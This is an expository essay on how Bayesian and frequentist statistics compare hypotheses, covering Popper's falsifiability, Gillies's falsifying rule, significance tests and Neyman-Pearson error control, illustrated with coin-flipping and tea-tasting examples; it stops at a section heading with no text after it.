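# Bayesian and frequentist comparison of hypotheses, and what stating a hypothesis in advance does for falsifiability

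## Hypotheses, probabilities and the meanings of "stated in advance"

Scientists compare hypotheses with data in two main ways. A frequentist asks how often a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur if a hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if such results would be very rare. A Bayesian asks how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another did, and shifts belief between them accordingly. Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson largely developed frequentist statistics in the first half of the twentieth century. Bayesian statistics is named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem was published in 1763, and owes much of its modern form to Harold Jeffreys and Bruno de Finetti.

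Bayesians and frequentists disagree about what a probability is. This leads them to disagree about whether a hypothesis can be tested without naming a rival to it, and whether it matters if a scientist thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Researchers are often told to state their hypotheses in advance, but this advice covers at least three different demands, and a reason for one is not necessarily a reason for the others.

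### A coin and some vocabulary

Suppose someone decides to flip a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. A fair coin gives 50 heads on average, but a run of 100 flips will usually miss 50 by a few. Both fair and biased coins can produce 60 heads, so the result rules out neither possibility. This is a problem for the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific hypothesis be open to refutation.

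In ordinary speech a hypothesis is any conjecture, but statisticians use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) defines a statistical hypothesis as one that determines a probability for each possible sample. For example, "the coin is fair" gives a probability for each possible number of heads, from 0 to 100. A model is a set of such hypotheses that share some assumptions. The usual model of a coin assumes that every flip has the same chance of heads, written $\theta$, and that no flip affects another. The unknown quantity $\theta$ is the model's parameter, and each value of it between 0 and 1 is a separate hypothesis. If the chance of heads changes during the experiment, because the coin wears down or the flipper gets better at controlling it, the shared assumptions are wrong and no value of $\theta$ is correct.

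A hypothesis is simple if it fixes every parameter, and so specifies the probability law completely, and composite if it leaves some parameter open. The terms come from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933). "The coin lands heads half the time" is simple, while "the coin is biased" is composite because it allows every value of $\theta$ except one half. A hypothesis can sound precise and still be composite. The claim that the average height in a population is 170 centimetres leaves open how widely heights vary around that average, and without knowing this nobody can work out how probable a given sample is. Neyman and Pearson's own example was a bell-shaped distribution with a stated mean and an unstated spread. The null hypothesis is the one a significance tester sets out to reject, which for the coin is that $\theta$ equals one half.

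The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually turned up. For 60 heads in 100 flips the likelihood of any particular $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = \binom{100}{60}\,\theta^{60}(1-\theta)^{40}.$$

The first factor counts the orders in which 60 heads can fall among 100 flips. It is the same for every $\theta$, so it cancels when one likelihood is divided by another, and people who recorded the exact sequence would get the same ratios as people who recorded only the total. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in a draft textbook chapter called *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), pointed out that the same expression has two names depending on what varies. It is called a sampling distribution when the hypothesis is fixed and the data vary, and a likelihood when the data are fixed and the hypothesis varies. The values of a sampling distribution add up to one, but those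 of a likelihood need not.

A likelihood is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way. In *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026) considered a coin that lands heads five times out of five. If the coin has heads on both sides, that result was certain, so the two-headed hypothesis has a likelihood of 1. The fair coin has a likelihood of 1/32. Yet few people who borrowed a coin from a friend and saw five heads would conclude that it had no tails side, because they would think such coins too rare. Likelihoods leave out how probable a hypothesis was before the flips.

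### Two readings of probability

Whether it makes sense to put a number on that thought depends on what probabilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts. The first is physical. A radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years, whatever anyone thinks about it. The second is a person's degree of confidence, as when someone expects rain in Canberra this week but isn't sure of it. The third is how strongly evidence supports a claim, such as how strongly seismological data support the forecast of a Californian earthquake. In statistics, the main division is between physical probability and the other two, which both concern knowledge or belief.

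Frequentists treat probability as a feature of the physical world. They say a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads when it lands heads half the time in a long series of similar flips. (Some prefer to speak of a tendency in the coin and its flipping, which shows up in the long series.) For them, the hypothesis "this coin is fair" has no probability, or none worth calculating, because there is no series of occasions on which the same coin is sometimes fair and sometimes not. But a method for judging hypotheses does have a long-run frequency of error. Neyman and Pearson therefore gave up hope of knowing whether each separate hypothesis was true, and looked for rules that would not lead their users into error too often over many uses.

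Bayesians use probability to measure degrees of belief, so they can assign a probability to a hypothesis. Degrees of belief are often interpreted through betting. Believing something to degree 3/4 means being willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. Ramsey and de Finetti used this idea to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the rules of probability, because anyone whose beliefs break those rules can be sold a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The betting interpretation is awkward for hypotheses like "$\theta$ equals one half", because no one can ever settle the bet for certain. Some Bayesians defend the same rules on other grounds, for instance as an extension of logic. Some accept any starting beliefs that are consistent with one another, while others add constraints, such as giving equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not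 distinguish.

A Bayesian can still believe in physical chances. For example, a Bayesian can be 90 per cent confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. A frequentist will accept the 50 per cent as a claim about the coin, but will not count the 90 per cent, which is the person's degree of belief, as a probability. Likelihoodists, among them Ian Hacking, A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall, belong to neither camp. They compare hypotheses by their likelihoods and treat the comparison as a measure of evidence, but do not assign probabilities to the hypotheses themselves.

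### Bayes' rule

Bayesians call a probability that leaves out the data under analysis a prior probability, or a prior, and the probability that takes the data into account a posterior probability. Bayes' rule connects the two. Its handiest form uses odds, that is, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

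Here $D$ is the data, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

Jaynes illustrated Bayesian updating with eleven machines that make widgets, each filling its own unlabelled box. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh, the bad machine, makes one in three. An inspector picks a box. Before the inspector opens it, the odds that it came from the bad machine are 1 to 10. The inspector then draws a defective widget. The probability of that result is 1/3 for the bad machine and 1/6 for a good one, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds double to 2 to 10. The box still probably came from a good machine. If the boxes are large, each further defective widget doubles the odds, and after four in a row they are 16 to 10 in favour of the bad machine. A sound widget lowers the odds, multiplying them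 by 4/5.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, and frequentists do not dispute it. They can also accept the prior in the warehouse example, because it is a frequency. If the inspector picks the box at random, one pick in eleven will be a box from the bad machine. For the coin with 60 heads, nobody knows what stock of coins it came from or what share of them are biased, so a Bayesian who wants posterior odds has to supply the prior odds by judgement. Much of the disagreement between the two schools is about that step.

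The word "prior" also has two meanings. A model prior is the probability of a whole hypothesis, such as a one-in-ten probability that the coin is biased. A parameter prior gives the probabilities of the different values of the unknown quantities within one hypothesis. For example, if the coin is biased, a chance of heads near 0.55 may be more believable than one near 0.95. Neither kind of prior has to come first in time. Jaynes insisted that "prior" marks a logical distinction between the data of the problem at hand and everything else a person knows. He mentioned scientists who had collected their data and then, before analysing them, received surprising news that changed their ideas about how to do the analysis. The news was still prior information even though it arrived after the data.

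### What "a prior hypothesis" can mean

Someone who asks for a prior hypothesis may mean an explicit hypothesis, which is spelled out fully enough to give a probability to every possible result; a predesignated hypothesis, which the investigator fixed before seeing the data that test it; or a hypothesis that has a prior probability. A careful researcher may well supply all three at once, which is probably why people confuse them. In the coin example, it is easy to find each without the others.

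Suppose that a bystander sees the 60 heads and only then proposes that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. This hypothesis is fully explicit, since anyone can use it to calculate the probability of 60 heads, or of 43, but the bystander derived it from the data. It doesn't need a prior probability either. A likelihoodist would compare it with the hypothesis that the coin is fair without assigning a prior probability to either.

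Suppose that before the first flip somebody writes "this coin is biased" on a slip of paper and has a notary date it. The hypothesis has clearly been stated in advance, but it gives 60 heads no definite probability, because it specifies neither the direction of the bias nor its size. Results of 40, 60 or 97 heads would all fit it. The writer may also have had no particular degree of belief in it.

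Finally, suppose the coin's owner learns after the flipping that it came from a magic shop. Setting the flips aside, the owner judges that about one in five coins from such a shop is doctored, and so gives the hypothesis "this coin is doctored" a prior probability of 1/5. Nobody had thought of this hypothesis before the count, and it predicts nothing definite, because the owner has no idea what the doctoring does. The 1/5 is still a prior in Jaynes's logical sense, because it doesn't depend on the flips. Whether people who know the result can really set it aside is a separate question about psychology.

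A hypothesis is predesignated relative to a particular set of data. The bystander proposed 60 per cent after the first hundred flips, so the hypothesis is not predesignated for those, but it would be for another hundred. Preregistration relies on this relation. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes it as publishing a time-stamped plan of hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data or gaining access to them. One purpose is to expose "hypothesizing after results are known", in which a researcher fits a hypothesis to an interesting finding and reports it as if it had come first, sometimes without noticing. A time stamp does not make a vague hypothesis explicit, so the slip in the envelope could pass as a registration and still give no probability for 60 heads.

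Bayesian comparison requires a probability for the data under each hypothesis. If either is missing, there is no likelihood ratio to multiply the prior odds by, so the owner of the magic-shop coin could start with odds of 1 to 4 but could not update them. Aust and his colleagues used their five heads to show how much the result depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is a two-headed coin, the data favour it over a fair coin by a factor of 32. If the rival is a flipper who always starts with heads facing up, which past measurements suggest raises the chance of heads to about 51.5 per cent, the factor is only about 1.2. Aust and colleagues conclude that without an alternative, one can measure how badly the data conflict with a hypothesis, as a significance tester's p-value does, but not how much belief in it should change.

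A composite hypothesis such as "the coin is biased" can meet the requirement if it comes with a parameter prior. One can then average the likelihoods of the different values of $\theta$, weighting each by its prior probability, to get the marginal likelihood. The parameter prior is then part of what the hypothesis predicts, and a Bayesian cannot do without it. The model prior is easier to do without. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) notes that people who compare two hypotheses often give them equal prior probabilities or just report the Bayes factor, the ratio of the marginal likelihoods, and let readers supply their own prior odds.

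Whether Bayesian comparison also requires predesignation is disputed. Bayes' rule has no term for when someone thought of a hypothesis, which suggests that the timing is irrelevant. An old opposing view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls predictivism, is that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. Charles Sanders Peirce went further and held that a hypothesis should be accepted only if it has predicted successfully. Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who rejected predictivism, and argues that the supposed proofs that Bayesians must also reject it are fallacious. Even Bayesians who think timing makes no difference to a Bayes factor may want hypotheses recorded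 early. The psychologist Zoltan Dienes, for example, argued in *How Bayes factors change scientific practice* (2016) that a Bayes factor keeps its meaning whenever the analysis takes place, and also that Bayesian logic helps to explain the value of preregistration.

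## Popper's falsifiability and the problem of probability statements

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the English version of a book first published in Vienna in 1934, Karl Popper proposed a way to tell empirical science from metaphysics: a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it. Popper offered the criterion as a convention about what to call science and did not claim that everything else was meaningless. He thought metaphysical ideas such as atomism had sometimes helped science along.

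Popper based his account of science on refutation instead of verification because he believed that observations can refute a general law but there is no valid way to reason from them to its truth. No number of white swans entails that all swans are white, since the next one may be black, but a single black swan contradicts the claim. If a theory entails a prediction and the prediction is false, the theory is false. The reverse inference, from a true prediction to a true theory, is invalid.

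A theory is falsifiable if observations could contradict it, and falsified if scientists have rejected it because they accept observations that do. "All ravens are black" is falsifiable whether or not any white raven exists. Popper would not have called it falsified on the basis of a few stray reports. He required a reproducible effect, described by a low-level hypothesis that other people could check, such as "there is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo". Falsifiability is therefore a matter of logic, while falsification also involves decisions about which reports to accept, and Popper denied that anyone could conclusively disprove a theory. Falsifiability doesn't depend on when a theory was proposed, so one devised to fit existing data may be just as falsifiable as one that came before the data.

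### Content, improbability and corroboration

Some theories are easier to refute than others. For example, the hypothesis that all planets move in circles rules out more orbits than the hypothesis that they all move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any orbit that refutes the ellipse hypothesis also refutes the circle hypothesis, while an elongated ellipse refutes only the circle hypothesis. Popper said that the circle hypothesis therefore has more empirical content. He wanted scientists to prefer theories with as much content as possible, as long as they survived testing.

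This preference conflicts with a preference for probable theories. Because the circle hypothesis entails the ellipse hypothesis, it cannot be the more probable of the two on any evidence $e$:

$$P(\text{circles} \mid e) \le P(\text{ellipses} \mid e).$$

Popper denied that scientists look for highly probable hypotheses, as the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo explains in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018). He thought they look for bold and informative ones, and then for ingenious ways to refute them. Someone who valued high probability above everything else would do best to say as little as possible, or to state only tautologies, which are certain to be true.

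Popper also argued that in an infinite universe every universal law has a probability of zero, and that no finite amount of evidence can raise it. "All swans are white" implies that the first swan is white, that the second is, and so on. If these claims are independent and each has the same probability $r < 1$, the probability that the first $n$ are all true is $r^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Independence is a strong assumption, since it means that observing a million white swans does not change the probability that the next is white. Popper also gave an argument that does not assume independence. If every possible proportion of white swans among $n$ is equally probable, the probability that all of them are white is $1/(n+1)$, which also approaches zero.

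Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch avoided this result by choosing different priors. They proposed ranking the possible laws by simplicity and giving them positive probabilities that add up to no more than one, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Popper objected that a simple law is often a special case of a more complicated one, with some parameter set to zero, and that a special case cannot be more probable than the general law that includes it. This is correct, but a Bayesian can compare "the parameter is zero" with "the parameter is not zero". These hypotheses exclude each other, so the simpler one can be more probable. The zero probability of laws therefore depends on a choice of prior that Bayesians are free to reject, although Popper's point about content does not depend on that choice.

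Popper still needed a way to say that some theories had done better than others. He called a theory corroborated if it had survived severe tests, which were tests it had a good chance of failing. Counting favourable instances was not enough. People have seen a great many black crows, but Popper judged "all crows are black" to be less well corroborated than Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, which was a precise figure and so could have been wrong in many more ways. Corroboration describes how a theory has performed so far, not the probability that it is true.

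In later appendices Popper tried to measure corroboration by comparing the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis with its probability without that hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair. In one report, the share of heads in a million tosses was within 0.00135 of one half. In another, the share in a hundred tosses was within 0.135. A fair coin makes each report about 99.3 per cent probable, so judged by likelihood alone they support the hypothesis equally. But if every share of heads was equally probable beforehand, the first report had a probability of 0.0027 and the second 0.27. Popper's measure therefore gives the fair coin more credit for the first, which seems right.

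Popper also required the evidence to come from sincere attempts to overthrow the hypothesis, because anyone who wants to can select statistical evidence that favours it. He said no formula could capture this requirement. Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), complains that Popper never worked out the idea of severity adequately or developed it for statistics, which she has tried to do using error probabilities. Franke, in the lecture slides *Bayesian ideas in philosophy of science*, points out that Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own theory, whereas researchers who use significance tests usually try to refute a null hypothesis of no effect and treat success as support for their theory.

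### Why no run of flips contradicts a fair coin

Popper saw that probability was a serious difficulty for his criterion. If a coin is fair, the probability of 100 heads in 100 flips is $1/2^{100}$, or about 8 in $10^{31}$. Because that is not zero, 100 heads does not contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and neither would a million. Repeating the experiment does not help, because a series of freakish runs is one longer freakish run, which the hypothesis also allows. The only exceptions are hypotheses that give an outcome a probability of 0 or 1, such as "this coin always lands heads", which a single tail refutes.

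So a hypothesis can be explicit and still not be falsifiable in Popper's sense, if it gives every possible result a probability above zero. Popper admitted that this looked like "a fatal blow" to his ideas on method. Physicists often relied on probability hypotheses, for instance to explain the pressure of a gas by the collisions of its molecules, and he would not call this work unscientific.

Popper thought that probability hypotheses were worthless if people could use them without restriction. Suppose that particles move entirely at random. If the universe lasts long enough, there will almost certainly be some period in which they happen to move as the law of gravity requires. Somebody could then say that we live in such a period and that there is no law of gravity. The same story would "explain" any other regularity equally well, and no observation could count against it. Franke reports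 Popper as holding that a theory which makes observations merely unlikely is not scientific. In his book, Popper says this only about probability statements that people use without restriction. He also says that physicists usually know well enough when to treat a probability hypothesis as "practically falsified", and he tries to work out what rule they follow.

### Popper's rule

Popper proposed that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. If a hypothesis makes some deviation extremely improbable, but experimenters can produce it repeatedly, they should regard the hypothesis as refuted. A single occurrence is not enough. All the molecules of a gas might briefly gather in one part of their container, but a physicist who saw this could not reproduce it or rule out a mistake. Similarly, one very long run of heads would not refute the hypothesis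 that a coin is fair, but getting such runs whenever anyone flipped the coin would. The rule is a decision about method that logic alone doesn't require.

An obvious question is how improbable a deviation has to be. Popper's answer was that in physics it hardly matters. Suppose we decide to neglect deviations with a total probability of $\varepsilon$ or less. For $n$ flips of a fair coin, the share of heads will then stay within about

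$$\delta \approx \frac{z}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

of one half, except for deviations we have agreed to neglect. Here $z$ depends on $\varepsilon$. It is about 3.3 if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and about 4.9 if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. With $10^{20}$ events, which is the sort of number involved in the behaviour of a gas, the two choices give values of $\delta$ of about 1.6 and 2.4 ten-billionths. If instruments cannot detect deviations that small, any deviation they do detect is forbidden under either choice, and physicists don't need to say exactly which probabilities they neglect.

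With 100 flips, they do need to state their choice. The first choice allows anything from 34 to 66 heads and the second allows 26 to 74, so 70 heads refutes the fair coin under the first but not the second. Popper originally thought he could reduce other cases to the case of very large numbers without much difficulty. In a later note he was more doubtful and said these cases required "very subtle statistical methods".

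### Why improbability is not enough, and what Gillies added

Popper's rule cannot be replaced by the simpler rule of rejecting a hypothesis whenever the result is very improbable under it. If a coin is fair, every exact sequence of 100 flips has the same very small probability, whether it is all heads or a particular mix of heads and tails. Applied to sequences, the simpler rule would therefore reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair whatever the result.

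Getting 100 heads in 100 flips is suspicious because only one sequence has that many heads, whereas about $10^{29}$ sequences have exactly 50. It therefore helps to look at the number of heads instead of the exact sequence, since 50 heads has a probability of about 8 per cent. But in a long enough experiment, every number of heads is improbable. In a million flips the most probable number is exactly 500,000, and even that has a probability below one in a thousand. It would be absurd to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair because of that result.

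Allowing a set of results to be forbidden whenever its total probability is low, say under 5 per cent, is not enough either. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the probability of exactly 55 heads is just under 5 per cent. Someone who forbade only that result would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair after 55 heads but keep it after 100 heads.

The philosopher Donald Gillies tried to solve this problem in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971). Under his rule, the tester chooses a quantity to measure, calculates the probability of each value under the hypothesis, and marks off a set of values that will count as refutation. The total probability of this set must be small, and each value in it must be improbable compared with the most probable value. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, the quantity is the number of heads in 100 flips, and the limit on the total probability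 is 5 per cent. The results "39 or fewer" and "61 or more" satisfy both conditions, because together they have a probability of about 3.5 per cent and each value is less than a tenth as probable as 50 heads. Adding 40 and 60 heads would bring the total to about 5.7 per cent, so 60 heads would not refute the hypothesis.

Under the second condition, exactly 55 heads in 100 flips can't be forbidden on its own, because it is about three fifths as probable as 50. Neither can exactly 500,000 heads in a million flips, which is the most probable count. Exact sequences of flips are all equally probable, so no set of them is improbable compared with the rest, and the rule can't be used to test the hypothesis against them.

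Popper's rule works best for reproducible effects that involve enormous numbers of events, while Gillies's can be applied to a single experiment of ordinary size. Gillies's rule is also part of a larger view of probability. He argued that Popper's concept of falsifiability, rather than a definition of probability, should link probability to experience. In 1972 Popper added a note to his own book calling Gillies's paper a most important contribution. The 5 per cent limit is still a convention, though, as was Popper's decision to neglect small probabilities.

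A bigger problem is that the verdict depends on which quantity the tester chooses. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 flips. It lands heads exactly 50 times, so a test based on the number of heads gives no reason to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But a fair coin should give about 50 unbroken runs of the same face, and this one gives 100, so a test based on the number of runs gives overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis. Both tests follow the rule. A tester who sees the flips before choosing can also search for a quantity that makes them seem extreme, so it matters whether the test was chosen in advance.

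The rule soon drew criticism from critics including de Maré, in *A comment on Gillies's falsifying rule for probability statements* (1972), and Stephen Spielman, in *On the infirmities of Gillies's rule* (1974). Neyman and Pearson had already developed another way to choose a test, by considering what rival hypothesis might be true. Counting runs makes sense if the rival is that each flip affects the next, and counting heads makes sense if the rival is that the coin favours one side. Gillies criticised their theory of testing in detail, and his own rule does not involve a rival hypothesis.

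### Which assumption a failed prediction refutes

Even if everyone agrees that a result is forbidden, it may be unclear what it refutes. The coin that alternates between heads and tails may well have a chance of one half of landing heads. The more likely mistake is the assumption that the flips are independent. This is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem, which takes its name from the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Scientists almost never derive a prediction from a theory $T$ alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions $A$, for example about their instruments or about the conditions of the experiment. If $T$ and $A$ together entail a prediction that turns out to be false, what follows is

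$$\text{not } (T \text{ and } A),$$

so at least one of them is false, but logic doesn't settle which.

A failed prediction counts against a theory together with the assumptions used to derive the prediction, so the error may lie in either. In the nineteenth century, astronomers calculated the path of Uranus using Newton's theory of gravity and an assumption about which planets exist. Uranus departed from that path, and some astronomers suspected that an unknown planet was disturbing it. The search led to Neptune, which showed that the assumption was wrong. Mercury also departed from its calculated path, and astronomers again suggested an unknown planet, this time one closer to the Sun. They never found it. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the discrepancy.

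Popper accepted the logical point that a failed prediction refutes the whole system from which scientists derived it. He replied with another rule of method, that scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis to save a theory only if it makes the system easier to refute. The Neptune hypothesis meets this condition because astronomers could use it to work out where to point their telescopes. As an example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis, Popper chose George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving bodies contract, which was meant to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments with light failed to detect the Earth's motion. Popper said that the proposal had no falsifiable consequences. He later conceded that this was a mistake, and said only that the proposal was less testable than Einstein's special relativity. Since Popper misjudged his own example, other people will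 probably find the rule hard to apply too.

Popper's rule also does not say which part of a refuted system to change. He left this largely to the scientist's instinct, and warned that the faulty part may be something nobody thought to question. Einstein, for instance, made progress by changing the concept of simultaneity.

*Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) discusses both planets and concludes that scientists can reject a theory only in comparison with a rival. Costa treats auxiliary assumptions as parts of the models that a Bayesian compares, and claims that Popper's mature view of falsification was also comparative. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* makes a somewhat weaker claim, that scientists usually have another hypothesis ready before they refute the first, and usually design the refuting experiment to decide between the two. This leaves room for exceptions. A family of white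 ravens refutes "all ravens are black" even if nobody has a better theory of the colour of ravens.

No result can logically contradict a probability hypothesis, as a white raven would contradict "all ravens are black", because every result is possible under it. Statisticians therefore have to decide which results to treat as ruled out by the hypothesis, and whether they may reject it before anyone has proposed an alternative.

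## The case for significance tests and control of error rates

The significance test is the most common way to decide which results count against a probability hypothesis. According to *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (Lehmann, 1993), Fisher, Neyman and Pearson all wanted to test hypotheses without first giving them prior probabilities. They disagreed about much else, including whether a test needs an alternative hypothesis.

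### A test step by step

To test whether a coin is fair, one first states the null hypothesis that $\theta$ equals one half and the flips are independent. One then chooses a test statistic, a number calculated from the data that gets larger as the data depart further from what one would expect under the null hypothesis. For the coin, this could be the distance between the number of heads and 50. Next, one works out how probable each value of the statistic would be if the null hypothesis were true. After flipping the coin, one calculates the p-value, which is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. One rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below a threshold, usually 0.05.

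With 60 heads in 100 flips the distance from 50 is 10. Results of 60 or more heads are at least that far away, and so are results of 40 or fewer. If $X$ is the number of heads, the p-value is

$$p = P(X \ge 60) + P(X \le 40) = 2\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 0.057.$$

This is above 0.05, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the tester only wanted to know whether the coin favours heads, the statistic would be the number of heads, only results of 60 or more would count, and the p-value would be about 0.028, low enough to reject. Statisticians call the first test two-sided and the second one-sided. Someone who waits to see which face is ahead and then does a one-sided test in that direction will reject about 9 per cent of fair coins, although each one-sided test on its own rejects fewer than 5 per cent.

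Significance tests also count results that did not happen, such as 75 heads, which may seem odd. Fisher gave a reason in his best-known example, from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, which an anthology reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, tells her that four are of each kind, and asks her to sort them. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so if she is guessing, she will get them all right one time in 70. In 16 of the 70 ways, she gets three of each kind right. Including the perfect score, she would do at least that well 17 times in 70, or 24 per cent of the time, so three of each is poor evidence that she can taste the difference.

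Fisher then imagined the numbers reversed, with 16 ways to get a perfect score and only one way to get three of each right. Three of each would now be rare, but it would be absurd to treat it as a sign of ability when people guessing would often do better. A significance test therefore counts the observed result together with all results that would be stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. This also solves the earlier problem of exactly 55 heads, because 55 or more heads is not improbable if the coin is fair.

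The calculation for the tea assumes that each of the 70 arrangements is equally probable. Fisher achieved this by randomising the order, because he thought an experimenter could not make the cups identical. They would always differ a little in thickness, temperature or strength. Even if the woman always chooses the four warmest cups, a random process has a 1 in 70 chance of having put the milk first in exactly those four.

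### What the p-value does not mean

A p-value of 0.028 does not mean that the coin has a 2.8 per cent chance of being fair. Suppose a box contains 1,000 coins, of which 990 are fair and 10 land heads 60 per cent of the time, and somebody flips each coin 100 times. About 28 of the fair coins and 5 of the biased ones will land heads at least 60 times, so roughly five in six of the coins with a one-sided p-value of 0.028 or less will be fair. A different mixture would change that fraction without changing the p-value for 60 heads.

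The p-value also does not measure how biased the coin is. A result of 500,950 heads in a million flips would give nearly the same two-sided p-value as 60 in 100, even though only 50.1 per cent of the flips were heads. Nor is one minus the p-value the probability that a second experiment will agree with the first. If the coin's true probability of heads is 60 per cent, another 100 flips have only about a 54 per cent chance of producing 60 or more heads.

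These mistakes are very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of research methods. They found misunderstandings in every group, including the belief that a p-value is the probability of a hypothesis. The studies asked different questions of different people, so the review could not give one overall error rate, and a few questionnaires marked a wrong answer as correct. Still, the same confusions turned up over six decades. Switching from p-values to confidence intervals, which give a range of values for the unknown quantity, reduced some errors but left many others.

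A defender of significance tests can fairly say that people misreading a method doesn't make it wrong. But the misreading suggests that many researchers want to know how probable their hypothesis is, and a significance test cannot give them that probability.

### Fisher's test and Neyman and Pearson's

Fisher's test has no alternative hypothesis, so the rivals to the null hypothesis can be vague. The woman either does well enough to cast doubt on the null hypothesis or she doesn't, and nobody has to say how often she would be right if she did have the ability. Fisher thought the null hypothesis had to be exact, because the experimenter uses it to calculate the probabilities. It must be explicit at least about the statistic, and "She can tell the difference" cannot be a null hypothesis because it does not specify how often she is right. "She is never wrong" could be one, and a single mistake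 would refute it.

Neyman and Pearson asked why a tester should use one statistic rather than another, a question Lehmann says Fisher had not asked. They answered that the choice depends on the alternatives to the null hypothesis. They distinguished a type I error, rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, from a type II error, failing to reject it when it is false. The power of a test against a given alternative is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis if that alternative is true. Neyman and Pearson proposed limiting the probability of a type I error and then choosing the test with the most power.

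They solved this problem completely for the case where both hypotheses are simple. The most powerful test rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio is above some cut-off. If the null hypothesis is that $\theta$ is 0.5 and the alternative is that it is 0.6, the ratio for $x$ heads in 100 flips is

$$\frac{L(0.6)}{L(0.5)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{100-x}.$$

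This depends only on the number of heads and rises with it, so the best test against this alternative counts heads.

Naming an alternative also lets researchers plan an experiment. A test that rejects the hypothesis of a fair coin after 39 or fewer heads or 61 or more in 100 flips has a type I error probability of about 3.5 per cent. If $\theta$ is 0.7, the power is about 98 per cent, but if it is 0.6 the power is only 46 per cent, and if it is 0.55 the test will miss the bias more than 85 per cent of the time. Detecting a bias that small reliably requires more flips. With 1,000 flips and a threshold of 0.05, the power against 0.55 is about 88 per cent.

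Which error matters more depends on the circumstances. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges must agree before a court convicts a prisoner. Requiring more votes means convicting fewer innocent people but acquitting more guilty ones. Neyman and Pearson thought mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but they left the balance to the investigator.

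According to Lehmann, Fisher objected that a type II error makes no sense in a significance test, because failing to reject a null hypothesis does not mean accepting it. Fisher also said that nobody can calculate the probability of such an error without knowing which alternative is true, and that an experienced researcher already knows what kind of discrepancy to look for. Lehmann agrees that failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it, but does not think this is a reason to stop calculating power. Fisher did care about power in practice. He said that using twelve cups of tea instead of eight would make the experiment more sensitive, because the woman could get one cup of each kind wrong and still have a significant result. By guessing, she would do at least that well only 37 times in 924.

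Fisher and Neyman also disagreed about what a test is for. Neyman described testing as "inductive behaviour", a rule for acting that leads to few mistakes over many uses. Fisher saw it as reasoning from the evidence in a particular case. He said that no scientist rejects hypotheses at the same fixed significance level year after year, although his own tables had encouraged this by listing only a few standard levels. Pearson stayed out of the argument about behaviour and said he had always regarded a test as a means of learning.

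Lehmann thinks the two theories are mostly compatible. A researcher can calculate power when planning the experiment, then report the exact p-value and say whether it passes a threshold. It is harder to decide which repetitions the error rate should refer to. In a 1958 example from David Cox, a coin flip decides whether a researcher measures something with a precise instrument, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, or a rough one, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The null hypothesis is that the true value is zero, and the researcher rejects it if the reading is above 2.62. Over many repetitions, including the coin flip, the rate of type I errors is 5 per cent, but it is about 0.4 per cent with the precise instrument and 9.5 per cent with the rough one. Fisher would have used the rate for the instrument the researcher actually had. That seems right for a scientific conclusion,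 but Lehmann admits that there is no general principle for choosing the relevant repetitions in less obvious cases.

### What the tester must fix in advance

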